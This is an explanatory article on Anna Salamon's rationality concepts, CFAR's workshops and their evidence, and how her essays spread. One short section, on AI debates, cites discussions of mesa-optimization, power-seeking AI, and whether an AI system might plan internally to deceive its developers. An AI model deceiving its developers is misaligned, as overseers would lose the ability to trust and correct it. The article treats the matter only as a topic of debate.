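# Anna Salamon's concepts and their spread in rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety writing

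## Who Anna Salamon is, and "Humans are not automatically strategic" (2010)

Anna Salamon is the president and a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. She has written on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, since its early days, and several phrases from her posts have become common among its readers. The best known are "humans are not automatically strategic", "bucket errors", "reality-masking puzzles" and "narrative syncing". All four describe ordinary obstacles to thinking clearly or acting well, in one person or in a group.

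According to CFAR's staff page, Salamon has degrees in mathematics and Great Books, and previously did machine learning research for NASA and statistics for the study of viruses that infect bacteria. She left graduate school in philosophy in 2008 to work on AI risk and on building a community around rationality. She did this first at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until after its 2012 summit, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's page *Anna Salamon* still lists her as a director.

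LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as its main authors. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and seeded it with his own essays, arranged to be read in order. Readers call these essays the Sequences and treat them as common background. Many LessWrong readers also belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, has an entry on LessWrong that describes its purpose as improving epistemic rationality, which means having accurate beliefs, and instrumental rationality, which means achieving one's goals. Salamon's 2010 essay is about instrumental rationality, which she thought LessWrong had not yet taught in much detail.

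### The comedian and the calculus test

The essay began as a reply to another user's post, *A "Failure to Evaluate Return-on-Time" Fallacy* (Lionhearted, 2010), which observed that most smart people spend their time on semi-productive things while far more productive opportunities go unused. The post's example, which it calls somewhat silly, is a man who wants only to become the best comedian ever and prepares by watching re-runs of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. He may pick up a gag or two, but he would learn more from recordings of good stand-up or comedians' memoirs, and most from an open-mic night.

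A second example was the founder of the software company Omniture, who noticed that two people selling to other businesses brought in 90% of its revenue, while sixty people sold to consumers. He moved 58 of the sixty to business sales. Lionhearted thought that many people could make a similar change but never do, and wondered why. The suggested reasons included procrastination, fear of success and fear of standing out.

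Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, answered with a different question: why will a randomly chosen eight-year-old fail a calculus test? Most possible answers are wrong, and nothing guides the child to the right ones. Fear of success isn't needed to explain the failure, since a rock would fail too. She guessed that adult goals work the same way, because most courses of action are extremely ineffective and no strong evolutionary or cultural force has pushed people towards the narrow range of behaviour that would work. Her footnote gives everyday examples. People go through long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. People who type for hours a day still type with two fingers. Even unusually numerate people take precautions against illness and car accidents without looking up how likely either is.

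If failure is the default, as the analogy suggests, a hidden motive isn't needed to explain why someone chooses a poor method, and the interesting cases are the people who choose well. But the analogy is loose, because the eight-year-old has never encountered calculus, whereas the comedian surely knows that open-mic nights exist. The number of wrong answers does little to explain why someone who knows a better method doesn't use it, so Salamon relies on a second claim, about motivation, to explain these cases.

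### The eight habits

Salamon grants that people have goals in a limited sense. They tell themselves and others stories about their aims, look for activities that fit those stories, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the result. She then lists eight things that would help anyone reach a goal but that people do not do automatically. She does not apply the whole list to a single goal, but an ordinary example shows what each item involves. Suppose a woman wants to learn Spanish so that she can talk with her partner's parents.

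- **(a) Ask what one is trying to achieve.** She wants conversation with two particular people. Reading novels or passing an examination would be a different project.
- **(b) Ask how one could tell, and how to track progress.** She settles on a test: a twenty-minute phone call without switching to English, tried once a month.
- **(c) Become strongly curious about information that would help.** She finds herself wanting to know how adults get to the point of conversation, as she might want to know the end of a story. This item is a feeling, and she cannot simply decide to have it.
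- **(d) Gather that information.** She asks three people who learned a language as adults what they did. She also looks at her own record, including the evening class that she dropped after six weeks.
- **(e) Test many different methods, including unfamiliar ones, and keep track.** She gives two weeks each to a tutor, to radio programmes and to flashcards. The tutor makes her uncomfortable, and she tries the lessons anyway.
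- **(f) Put most of the remaining effort into what works best.** If the calls lengthen only in the weeks with the tutor, most of her hours go there. The founder of Omniture did the same with his sales staff.
- **(g) Make sure that the goal is really one's goal.** She may find that she mostly fears looking foolish in front of his parents, or doubts that the work is worth it when her partner can translate. She settles such doubts, and the budget, in advance so that they do not drain her every week.
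- **(h) Use surroundings and company to keep going.** She fixes the call for Sunday evenings and practises with a friend, so that a bad week does not end the project.

Most people who say they want to learn Spanish simply remember the goal and pick an activity that feels connected with it. Salamon thinks people choose most of their actions this way, from habit, impulse or convenience.

She argues that human beings are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence", and that their verbal reasoning has run ahead of the motivational systems that drive behaviour. She can reason that the glass floor of a tall building will hold her, or that exercise serves her goals, but her fears and appetites do not change to match. Training can change them. One can walk across the glass floor until the fear fades, or practise picturing ice cream as disgusting. But people do not automatically do that training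 either. On this account, a person could agree with everything on the list and still not act on it.

In the same passage, Salamon writes that perhaps 5% of the population could understand why such habits would be useful once someone pointed it out. This figure is a guess, and she gives no source for it. Her main claim depends little on the figure, because that claim is about the people who do understand and still do not act.

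### Objections

The essay was popular at once, and so was a comment criticising its readers. A user called Patrissimo wrote that LessWrong users preferred the fun of analysing biases to the dull trial and error of correcting them. He said Salamon had described a harmful, correctable failing, and commenters had responded by debating how intelligent the average person is. In his view, books and classes on time management did more for people than LessWrong did.

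Another commenter answered that LessWrong should then leave self-help to the self-help sites and concentrate on rationality as such. Salamon disagreed, arguing that the future depends on people who can both see what needs doing, especially about risks to human survival, and do it, so a single community should teach both. She also argued that the two kinds of skill strengthen each other, since many self-help books focus on how to think through a painful subject instead of shutting it out, which also helps people form accurate beliefs. Salamon offered no data, and neither did the commenter, who held that it is much easier to get someone to raise the share of their effort spent on what needs doing from 1% to 2% than to double their general productivity.

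Six days after the essay, Patrissimo (2010) expanded the comment into a longer argument in *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction*. He claimed that the hard part of pursuing a goal is keeping one's attention on the chosen task, and that a blog of short, entertaining posts trains the opposite. He thought such a blog did more harm than ordinary entertainment because readers count it as self-improvement. He contrasted reading LessWrong with deliberate practice, which research describes as effortful, aimed at a specific skill and not inherently enjoyable. He wanted a "rationality dojo", meaning local groups that meet in person, drill particular skills and pay their coaches. He admitted that his argument was brief and thinly supported, but said he kept it brief deliberately because he thought people like himself argued too much and acted too little. His best evidence was that everyone who had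 told him of useful practice through LessWrong credited local meetups. That is only a handful of self-reports, though CFAR's paid residential workshops later took a form similar to the dojo.

*How do I improve at being strategic?* (2021) describes some of the same trouble. It uses Salamon's list as a recipe for making plans, but reports finding little on LessWrong about how to train the skill itself. A reply pointed to a thirty-day course of exercises on the site.

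Other objections concern the goals themselves. One early commenter had tried for years to force his emotions into line with his plans, which brought him stress and tunnel vision. He had come to think that his feelings often judged better than his reasoning what would satisfy him, and that people may feel bound by goals their culture has set for them and that they do not share. Someone replied by asking how anyone could separate cultural goals from personal ones, and why a goal should be worse for having come from others. Salamon's item (g) partly addresses the worry, but it comes seventh, and a person who carries out (a) to (f) efficiently on a borrowed goal will only make more progress toward the wrong thing. Anyone using the list as a procedure would do better to start with (g).

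One commenter under Lionhearted's post gave a blunter explanation, arguing that the would-be comedian wants to watch television and calls it training to avoid admitting it, so his problem isn't one of method. A second commenter doubted this, since a man who only wanted to watch television could find something better than *Garfield*. Lionhearted agreed that self-deception about goals was a big part of the answer, but thought the question was still open for people whose purpose is clear and honest.

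Michael "Valentine" Smith (2026), in *Irrationality is Socially Strategic*, built a theory on that suspicion. Smith, another co-founder of CFAR, does not discuss Salamon's essay, but his account competes with hers. When a failing survives every attempt to remove it and the person cannot say why, Smith infers that it serves a purpose, nearly always a social one, because people correct for errors they gain nothing from, such as optical illusions, once they notice them. Someone who keeps starting and abandoning a gym routine may be getting camaraderie from the cycle. Someone whose partner gives way whenever she is upset has a reason to be upset often. The person cannot see the arrangement clearly, because it would stop working if they did. Smith's remedy has three steps: learn to keep discoveries about oneself private for a while, ask what social advantage the problem brings, and then change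 the circumstances to remove that advantage.

Several commenters doubted Smith's claim that a distorted belief can work better than a true one. Smith's example was a man who approaches a woman more successfully because he assumes she likes him. One commenter answered that the most successful men he had seen made no such assumption and did not worry about rejection. Another had written down the odds of a reply to each message he sent on a dating site, and low odds had not made him less confident. Smith agreed that a person can learn to face such situations truthfully, but maintained that the entanglement is real until then.

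If Salamon is right, someone who learns and practises a better method should improve and stay improved, whereas on Smith's view the same person will resist or relapse until the social incentives change. Smith's evidence is anecdotal. He says that he has no solid argument for why nearly all such problems should be social, and that he has tested his techniques only a little on people under heavy social pressure. He also assumes that a persistent problem must have an incentive behind it. The calculus test is a counterexample to that as a general rule, because nobody benefits from the child's wrong answers. His theory is more plausible for the narrower class of problems he has in mind. Salamon's account fits a two-finger typist who has never thought of taking a course, while Smith's may better fit a man who has abandoned nine gym memberships.

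### Spread and variants

A copy of Salamon's essay saved in July 2026 lists 180 posts and comments that link to it, 160 on LessWrong and 20 on the EA Forum.

| Period | Links to the essay |
|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | 76 |
| 2014–2017 | 27 |
| 2018–2021 | 17 |
| 2022–July 2026 | 60 |

Interest in the essay faded after the first years and then returned. All but two of the EA Forum links date from 2020 or later. Part of the revival clearly came from reading lists. The essay is in "Highlights from the Sequences", a shortened selection for newcomers, and summaries of that selection from July and August 2022 link to it. It also appears in a February 2022 EA Forum thread that asked which LessWrong posts the forum's members should read. From April 2022 it was further reading for "The Effectiveness Mindset", a chapter of the EA Handbook, the movement's introductory course. Italian and Portuguese versions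 of that reading list followed, and the Italian one marks the essay as optional.

The count is a rough measure. It includes notices of local meetups, and it counts a post twice if its author published it on both forums. A link may signal praise, disagreement or a passing allusion, and the count misses people who use the phrase without linking to the essay. It also doesn't measure whether anyone became more strategic, and comments from two EA Forum readers suggest that this may be difficult. One called the essay a favourite to reread and said the strategies are hard to keep in mind. The other agreed, said the strategies had not yet become habits, and considered putting sticky notes by the desk.

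A meetup plan from January 2023 addresses that difficulty by having people plan in a group, with a set time for each step. Participants spend five minutes listing what they want and five more making it specific, so that "health" becomes something like running five kilometres. They plan for ten minutes, then spend another ten imagining that the plan has failed and naming the most likely cause. Then they criticise one another's plans in pairs. NoSignalNoNoise (2024), in *Humans Can Be Manually Strategic*, used the plan's text to announce a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, timed for mid-January, when many people have already dropped their new year's resolutions. The exercise covers items (a), (b) and part of (g) fairly well, but an evening is too short for (e), which takes weeks of trying things and keeping records.

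In May 2026 the LessWrong user chrislakin wrote a version of Salamon's post for "inner work", meaning efforts to improve one's own or other people's emotional lives. It keeps Salamon's form but has a new list of things people do not automatically do. They do not automatically look for someone like themselves who has solved the problem and copy what that person did. Nor do they automatically avoid practitioners who keep no record of lasting results, check months later whether a client's life improved, or arrange to pay more when results last. The explanation at the end is closer to Smith's than to Salamon's. To explain why a person who wants to learn Chinese downloads a language game, chrislakin guesses that such people are optimising for something other than results. In the post, chrislakin thanks Robin Hanson and Kevin Simler, whose book *The Elephant in the Brain* argues that much human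 behaviour serves hidden social motives.

### Use in debates about AI

Some of the links to the essay come from discussions of AI risk. Commenters linked to it under "Conditions for Mesa-Optimization" (2019), which is about when training will produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and under a 2021 draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI. In December 2025 a comment linked to it under a post on why the case for alignment being hard seems alien to human intuitions. *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity* (2025) also links to it. That post is a dialogue, held at the end of 2023, about whether there are good arguments for expecting an AI system to plan internally to deceive its developers. All four disputes are partly about how far a capable system will plan and act in pursuit of goals.

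A claim about human beings can serve only as a counterexample in that dispute. People are intelligent enough to do science and run companies, but if Salamon is right, they do not systematically search for the best way to reach their goals. Human-level general intelligence would then not be enough by itself to produce strategic behaviour, and anyone who predicts that an AI system will be strategic would need a further reason.

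Her essay also gives grounds to think that such a reason may be easy to find. She attributes the failing to human minds having only just reached general intelligence, so more capable minds might not share it. The calculus argument assumes that no force guides people to the right answers. Developers apply such a force when they train a system on whether it completes long tasks, although training may teach it to be strategic only about the tasks they reward. Developers can also write the eight habits into the instructions a system receives with every task, whereas a person has to remember them despite the pull of appetite and routine.

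## Bucket errors and the CFAR curriculum (2012–2019)

From 2011, Salamon worked on how to give people the practice they need if they are not strategic by default. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes Jennifer Kahn of *The New York Times* on how this began: Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and Salamon volunteered to work out what to do about that.

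Salamon started with a week-long "mini-camp" in Berkeley in early summer 2011. MIRI paid for room and board because it wanted more capable people who might research existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) or fund such research. In her announcement, *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), she promised sessions on writing out one's goals, making rough numerical estimates and applying probability theory to daily life, and on body language, fashion and the risks from AI. She received 112 applications for just over twenty places. Three more camps followed in 2012, and that July the organisation took the name Center for Applied Rationality.

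The influence of *Humans are not automatically strategic* is easy to see in that announcement and the next one, *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), though neither mentions the essay. Both offered private appointments about careers, with statistics on earnings in different professions. In her footnote, Salamon had written that people fail to make this comparison before years of training. She had used the example before the essay, in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, she said that people act from roles and not from goals, and that they spend four years in medical school because the role of doctor matters to them, without doing basic research on salaries. The magazine's writer wondered why a role couldn't be a goal.

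CFAR published *Why CFAR?* at the end of 2013 to ask LessWrong readers for donations. CFAR's long-term goal was to "create people who can and will solve important problems", whatever those problems turned out to be. Such people would need accurate beliefs, a wish to do good, and competence, which included working hard and following through on plans. Salamon had already defended teaching clear thinking and competence together. Some commenters on *Why CFAR?* were unconvinced. One of them wanted instructors who had succeeded as scientists or entrepreneurs, but another commenter replied that nobody could have a track record in a subject that CFAR was still inventing.

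### What the classes taught

The Inner Simulator class starts from the idea that people's beliefs are what they expect to happen, which may differ from what they would say they believe. Participants picture an ordinary plan unfolding, notice what they expect to go wrong, and change the plan. Salamon and Smith told a colleague that the class was unsuccessful until instructors merged it with a class on the difference between professing a belief and anticipating its consequences. The combination, which they called Murphyjitsu, became one of CFAR's most popular techniques.

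In Goal Factoring, participants list what is good and bad about something they do, then look for alternatives that keep more of the good. For a time, instructors told them to name the result they wanted instead of saying "I'm studying for my exam because I'm a college student", which was also the lesson of the 2009 talk. A companion class, Units of Exchange, teaches people to compare different kinds of resources. Salamon's example is a doctoral student who could save four months by finishing early, so it would be well worth spending several hours working out how to get the adviser's permission.

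Double Crux is for two people who disagree. Each looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind on the main question if it turned out to be false. They try to find a crux they share, so they can argue about that instead. Hamming Questions is named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. Participants set a timer and write down the most important questions in their own lives.

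Julia Galef, CFAR's president until the end of 2016, wrote in *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality* (2013) that many of CFAR's techniques coordinate System 1 (fast, implicit reasoning) with System 2 (slow, explicit reasoning). Salamon's glass floor example from 2010 is a case where the two disagree.

Several classes also match particular items among her eight habits. Goal Factoring has people ask what they want (a) and whether they really want it (g). Units of Exchange and Hamming Questions help them put effort where it matters most (f). An exercise on the value of information, which many participants liked at the 2011 camp, helped them decide when gathering information (d) was worth the effort. Alumni reunions provided company (h). None of the four main classes covers testing many methods and keeping track (e), and a four-day workshop would have had little time for it.

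Salamon later described the same classes as training for thinking about AI. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she recalled that when someone raised the long-term future of AI, even good scientists tended to offer a stray intuition (AIs wouldn't harm us, because they are our offspring) and then lose interest. People usually do what their neighbours do, and she thought this habit kept them from thinking for themselves about such a subject. Someone who has used Inner Simulator to plan a week has learned to consult their own expectations without waiting for an expert, and can try the same with AI. Double Crux helps them question a vague feeling that AI is safe, or dangerous, until they can put their reasons into words. Goal Factoring trains them to look for options beyond the obvious ones, and Hamming Questions to choose deliberately what deserves their attention.

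This account is retrospective. In 2012 Salamon described the meetings about existential risk as entirely optional, and *Why CFAR?* did not commit the organisation to any one problem. One LessWrong user objected that rationality teaching should help people reach the goals they already have, not the goals the teacher wants for them. Someone else called this a false dichotomy and cited Salamon's 2010 essay. They argued that people often act on urges and that even the goals people state can be out of touch with reality.

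### Evidence from the workshops

The best evidence on whether the workshops helped comes from CFAR itself. Dan Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* followed people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015. About a week before their workshop, 196 filled in a survey, and 135 filled in another roughly a year later. Keys had no control group, because that would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. He reported each change as *d*, the difference between the average scores divided by the spread of scores before the workshop. With a *d* of 0.3, an average participant would move from the 50th percentile to the 62nd.

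| Measure | Change (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Some of the questions are similar to the eight habits. Participants said they tried a new technique every 22 days, compared with every 30 days before, which resembles (e). The measure of project work combined four questions, and answers improved on all but the one closest to (d), which was whether people look up what others did in similar projects.

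Almost all of this evidence is self-reported. Keys put less weight on the answers about planning for obstacles and about emotions, because the workshop teaches that both are good and graduates may have learned which answer sounds right. Those answers produced the two largest effects in the table. His tests of cognitive bias, which did not rely on self-reports, found no change, though he thought the sample was too small to detect one. On a logic puzzle, 34% answered correctly before the workshop and 43% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

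Keys also checked whether participants would have improved anyway. Those who waited longer between surveys had not improved more, which is evidence against steady growth with age. But people may also sign up when their lives are going badly and recover within a few months, and comparing waiting times does little to rule that out. Keys pointed out that many people sign up months ahead. He also asked five colleagues, who on average thought that participants arrived at a slightly high point, though five guesses are weak evidence. If none of the people who never answered the second survey had changed, the true effects would be 69% of those in the table.

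A randomised trial would have answered most of these doubts, and CFAR had run a small one in 2012. It found gains in emotional stability and in confidence about handling problems. CFAR had still not published the full results when the 2015 study came out, and a member of the control group complained that this made him trust the new data less. CFAR replied that the trial was too small to be informative, but that failing to write it up was a mistake.

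Even a perfect version of the 2015 study would have tested the workshop as a whole, including the friends people made there, rather than any single class. The study also did not try to measure what participants later did for the world. CFAR (2017) addressed that question in *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*, describing alumni who worked on AI safety and guessing what they would have done otherwise. CFAR conceded in its 2017 impact report that such guesses are hard to make. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave CFAR over a million dollars in 2016, had doubts about CFAR's management and saw only limited improvement in the previous two years. It made a possible exception for a 2015 summer programme that had helped MIRI recruit staff.

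### The child who misspelled "ocean"

In December 2016, the month CFAR announced a new focus on AI safety, Salamon published *"Flinching away from truth" is often about protecting the epistemology*, an essay that gave a different explanation of why people fail to think well. "Epistemology" here means a person's way of arriving at beliefs. LessWrong's entry on "bucket error" traces the term to this essay.

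A girl who wants to be a writer shows her teacher a story. The teacher points out that she misspelled "ocean" as "oshun", but the girl denies it. The teacher explains the rule, then tells her that noticing mistakes hurts but that she did make one. The girl bursts into tears and hides in the closet, insisting that she didn't misspell the word and that she *can* be a writer.

Salamon pictures the girl's mind as holding several questions in a single bucket: whether she spelled the word correctly, whether she can write, and whether she may go on trying to become a writer. Questions in the same bucket must have the same answer, which until now has been yes. Accepting the correction would change every answer to no, and she would give up an ambition because of one misspelled word. With only one bucket, she is better off rejecting the correction, which leaves her with a false belief about spelling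 but a reasonable belief about her future.

The teacher's advice to face the painful truth therefore makes things worse. A braver child would accept the correction and conclude that she must stop writing, which is a more serious error than the misspelling. The child needs separate buckets for these questions, so that she can change her answer about spelling without changing the others.

Salamon suspected that many, perhaps most, mental flinches work like this. In one of her examples, Adam is on a diet, and when Betty mentions studies suggesting that it may harm him, he tells her to stop because he needs to stay motivated. In another, Carol avoids looking for a flaw in her start-up because finding one might stop her from putting her full effort into it. As a child, Salamon was afraid to consider giving some of her allowance to the poor, because the argument for doing so seemed to require giving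 away all of it. One commenter recognised the pattern in his research. When he had an idea he thought was original, he didn't want to find out whether someone had already published it.

She offered no data and said her examples, of adults who gave up on mathematics after one failed quiz, were mostly guesswork. In 2010 she had argued that failure needs no hidden purpose, since most possible actions don't work, but in this essay she described failures that do have one. Smith later also theorized that stubborn irrationality protects something. He thought it nearly always protects a social advantage, while Salamon thought it often protects another belief or goal that the person is right to keep.

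### Salamon's remedy

When Salamon notices that she doesn't want to take in some information, she asks what would be bad about knowing it. Sometimes she imagines a button that would make her learn the fact, reaches for it and counts down, waiting for an objection. She may object, for example, that she would have to rethink all her plans if powerful AI might arrive soon.

She then lists the decisions the information does not force. She can consider whether AI might arrive soon, and even if it might, leave her plans alone if that turns out to be better. She promises herself time to get those decisions right separately. Next, she checks whether the thought is still unpleasant. If it is, she looks for whatever else is attached to it and repeats the process. She thinks the question through only when the aversion has gone.

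Her own example dates from 2008, when she was trying to save money and wanted a pizza. She noticed an urge to buy it before she could think about the cost. She believed that part of her correctly saw that buying the pizza might be fine, and that this part expected the rest of her to forbid it once the word "money" came up. She promised herself that she would buy the pizza if she still wanted it after thinking, and her resistance to thinking disappeared at once.

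The promise works only if she keeps it. She argued that if careful thought always ended in no pizza, her mind would learn to get the pizza by other means, such as distorting her beliefs about money. She compared this to a programmer whose program returns 5 instead of 7 and who simply adds 2 to the output, which corrects that case but may make others wrong. For Salamon, the main harm in rationalising a purchase is the damage to later decisions about money.

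Before this, she had disapproved of her flinches and tried to push through them. She recommended *Focusing*, by the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin, as a fuller guide to finding out what an aversion is about. She also credited Yudkowsky with a similar rule for choosing a flat, which was to calculate how the options compare on rent and commuting time and then, if the sums give the wrong answer, to do the right thing anyway. The rule is useful because people who know they may overrule the sums have no reason to cheat while doing them, though taken alone it could excuse ignoring any calculation.

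### Buckets, implications and arrows

One commenter restated the idea in logic. Let *X* be "I misspelled 'ocean'" and *Y* be "I can't be a writer".

1. The girl already believes that *X* implies *Y*.
2. The teacher asserts *X*.
3. If she accepts *X*, she must conclude *Y*.
4. She cannot accept *Y*.
5. So she denies *X*.

She validly infers "not *X*" from "*X* implies *Y*" and "not *Y*". The implication is false and she should reject it, but she has never noticed that she believes it.

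This version is clearer than the bucket metaphor but captures less, because an implication runs only one way. When two questions share a bucket, good news about one is taken as good news about the other, just as bad news is. A girl with a single bucket should also take a perfect spelling test as proof that she will be a writer. The metaphor therefore predicts overconfidence after praise as well as distress after criticism.

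Another commenter thought that Salamon should have drawn causal diagrams, with arrows from the misspelling to "I can't write" and from there to "I can't be a writer", so that the girl could test each one. Someone replied that such a chain is a justification after the fact, since a child's mind probably works by a vaguer sense of similarity, and that the bucket is meant as a memorable symbol for the problem. Another reply was that the girl may not have separate ideas to draw arrows between, so discovering that there are three questions is already a large part of the cure. The critic answered that when people ask themselves what would be bad about knowing *X*, they usually say "because then *Y*", and a diagram might as well record the direction. That seems right for Salamon's remedy, which begins with that question. The bucket is more useful earlier, for someone who has only noticed a strong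 reaction and doesn't yet know what caused it.

### The handbook version

CFAR's handbook for workshop participants has a chapter called *Bucket Errors*, in which the girl is called Sally and is used to gold stars. According to the chapter, the idea came from CFAR's staff and "has no formal research behind it", though it had resonated with a majority of alumni. The chapter's author called the commenter's logical summary "exactly apt" and added it with permission.

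The main addition is the opposite error, having too many buckets. If Sally put every criticism of her writing in its own bucket, she would never see a pattern, and no amount of evidence could affect her ambition. One workshop graduate with social anxiety found they had no bucket for the question "am I well-liked?", only dozens of separate memories of people and compliments. The graduate reported that gathering these memories under one question markedly improved their mood. This correction is important because Salamon's remedy could otherwise protect any belief from any evidence. Spelling does matter slightly to a writing career, and a fatal flaw in Carol's start-up would be a good reason to close it.

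The chapter also links bucket errors to question substitution, studied by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Asked how likely it is that a woman called Linda is a feminist, they judge how much she resembles one. Asked what they would pay to save 2,000 birds or 200,000, they seem to price the same mental picture of a few birds. Similarly, someone asking whether a plan will succeed may instead answer whether they can imagine it succeeding. On this reading, Sally is about to decide whether she is a good writer by answering an easier question, whether she spelled "ocean" correctly.

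Kahneman's research on substitution supports only part of the idea of bucket errors. It shows that people answer the wrong question because the right one is hard. Salamon's distinctive claim is that people reject true information to protect themselves from a bad inference, which this research does not test.

The claim is also easy to misuse. In one of the handbook's examples, Bryce, a student interested in effective altruism, keeps cutting off a friend's talk of existential risk by calling it a "Pascal's mugging", an argument that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous outcome. According to the handbook, Bryce is flinching. But Bryce may just think the argument is bad, and the diagnosis gives an observer no way to tell which is true. Salamon's procedure is safer because people apply it to themselves.

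### Later variants

A tutorial that first appeared under a pseudonym in 2017 uses the same cases and explains that Bryce fears having to sacrifice everything else if the risk is real. It recommends Bayesian reasoning, which weighs evidence by how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under another. In its example, a friend says your hair looks cool. If the friend would say so about as often when it doesn't, the compliment is almost no evidence that it does.

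The same method applies to the girl. If, to use invented figures, 95% of future writers misspell a common word at her age and 98% of other children do, the correction multiplies her odds of becoming a writer by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, so they barely change. The tutorial advises showing her the evidence, such as a typo in a published book or a favourite author's messy first drafts. Unlike Salamon's remedy, which separates the questions, this method measures how strongly they are connected, so it also works when the connection is partly real. The tutorial acknowledges that it does not fully explain how the new buckets form.

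*Levers error*, a short post, applies the idea to actions. Its author wants to clean a messy room but feels tired before starting. The only way the author knows to begin cleaning also leads to endless small decisions about where to put odd objects, as if one lever controlled both. Deciding in advance to put the odd objects in a box separates the two, and the motivation returns. The calculus test in Salamon's 2010 essay did not explain cases where people know a good method and still avoid it. In some of these cases, people may be avoiding something else that they expect to come with the method.

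LessWrong's entry compares bucket errors to equivocation, to identification in Buddhism, and to what psychotherapists call fusion, in which a person treats a thought as if it were a fact. The history of the AI Alignment Forum's *Bucket Errors* page shows that a reader filed two reports about superposition in neural networks under the term. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. One of the reports used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that researchers train to separate the features, much as Salamon's girl needs more buckets. Unlike the girl, a network has no ambition to protect, and it can often still distinguish features in superposition because few of them are active at once.

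## Reality-masking puzzles and Salamon's criticism of CFAR's own teaching (2020)

In January 2020, Salamon's *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* examined how CFAR's own teaching might stop people from thinking well. She compared an art such as mathematics, music or marketing to a coral reef. Polyps build the reef for their own reasons and other creatures live in it, just as the people who create an art leave methods that others use for other purposes. She asked which problems had shaped CFAR's methods, and whether some of them had led people to see less.

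### The whittler and the tutor

A child whittling a stick with a pocket knife is working on what Salamon calls a reality-revealing puzzle. The child tries a cut, sees what happens, and gradually learns how bark, blade and fingers behave. People also solve reality-masking puzzles by trial and error, but in doing so they learn to hide part of the world from themselves or others.

Salamon's example is her own work as a maths tutor. After some months, she realised that she had unconsciously learned to cue her pupils into acting as if her words made sense, even when they didn't. She does not describe the cues, but the process might have gone like this:

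1. She explains a step, the pupil looks blank, and she feels that she has failed.
2. Without planning to, she varies her delivery. One day she ends with a confident "so that's clear?" and a smile.
3. The pupil nods, though he hasn't followed, and she feels relieved.
4. The relief makes her more likely to end the next explanation in the same way.
5. The pupil learns that nodding ends an awkward moment, so he nods sooner.
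6. She sees fewer blank faces each month and believes that her teaching is improving, while she knows less and less about what her pupils understand.

Unlike the eight-year-old in Salamon's calculus example, the tutor has something to guide her, but it misleads her. She follows some of the 2010 essay's advice by trying different methods and keeping the ones that seem to work. But she measures success the wrong way, and a short written test after each lesson would have exposed the mistake.

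Most activities mix the two kinds of puzzle. The whittling child may also be learning not to notice when a carving falls short of what she hoped for. Losing a skill does not by itself make a puzzle reality-masking. Someone who learns the Dvorak keyboard layout may get worse at the usual one, but only as a side effect. The tutor, by contrast, was rewarded precisely when the sign of confusion disappeared.

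Salamon named mathematics, computer science and the English language as arts that greatly improve people's ability to see reality. She said skill in sales and marketing impairs it, for the seller as well as the customer. One commenter objected that good marketers have to find out what customers want, which leads to better products, and that useful products don't sell themselves. By Salamon's account, a salesperson could be learning both kinds of skill at once.

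### Which process is learning about which

Several readers found the definition unclear, so Salamon offered another in the comments. She defined tinkering as fiddling with something and letting its responses affect what one tries next, and a puzzle as anything that gets a particular person or animal to tinker. A rubber toy filled with peanut butter is a puzzle for some dogs, and getting along with Amy may be a puzzle for Bob but not for Carol, who ignores the problem.

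Salamon's more precise definition depends on which process is learning to predict, manipulate or screen off which other process. When the child whittles, part of the child's core "I", as Salamon calls it, learns to predict the wood and the knife. When the tutor teaches, a process outside the tutor's core "I" learns to screen that "I" off from evidence about her pupils.

Salamon meant this to extend the distinction between reasoning and rationalization, which means starting from a conclusion and looking for arguments to support it. Rationalization usually takes place in one mind, but the tutor's error also involves her pupils, because she learns to influence them and their responses then mislead her. A colleague who checked only her reasoning might find nothing wrong, since pupils who nod usually do understand. To find the error, the colleague would also need to know how she had come to get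 so many nods.

Ben Pace, a LessWrong moderator, asked whether masking is a property of the puzzle or of how someone approaches it. Like Salamon, he had tutored maths, but he was unpaid and did it because his mother told him to, so he had little reason to care about results. He drew diagrams, had fun, and noticed no masking. Salamon replied that puzzles are specific to a person, and connected his experience with the idea that curiosity is the first virtue of rationality. This narrows the term, since tutoring would be reality-masking only for someone who needs the lesson to look successful.

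Salamon herself raised a harder case, in which someone's explicit reasoning reaches strange conclusions about anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe anything. A gut feeling tells them not to take the argument seriously, so they stop thinking about it. The reasoning and the gut feeling both belong to the core "I", and one is already hiding something from the other. A teacher who helps this person override the feeling would reveal more to the reasoning but mask more from the gut. Salamon did not know what helping would mean here, and her definition can't settle it, because it assumes a single "I" whose view of the world gets better or worse.

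Salamon wrote that she was "not all that satisfied" with the distinction. She wanted something as clear as the existing account of rationalization that would also work for groups, but said she did not have it yet. She later added to the essay that getting help with this was perhaps her main reason for writing it.

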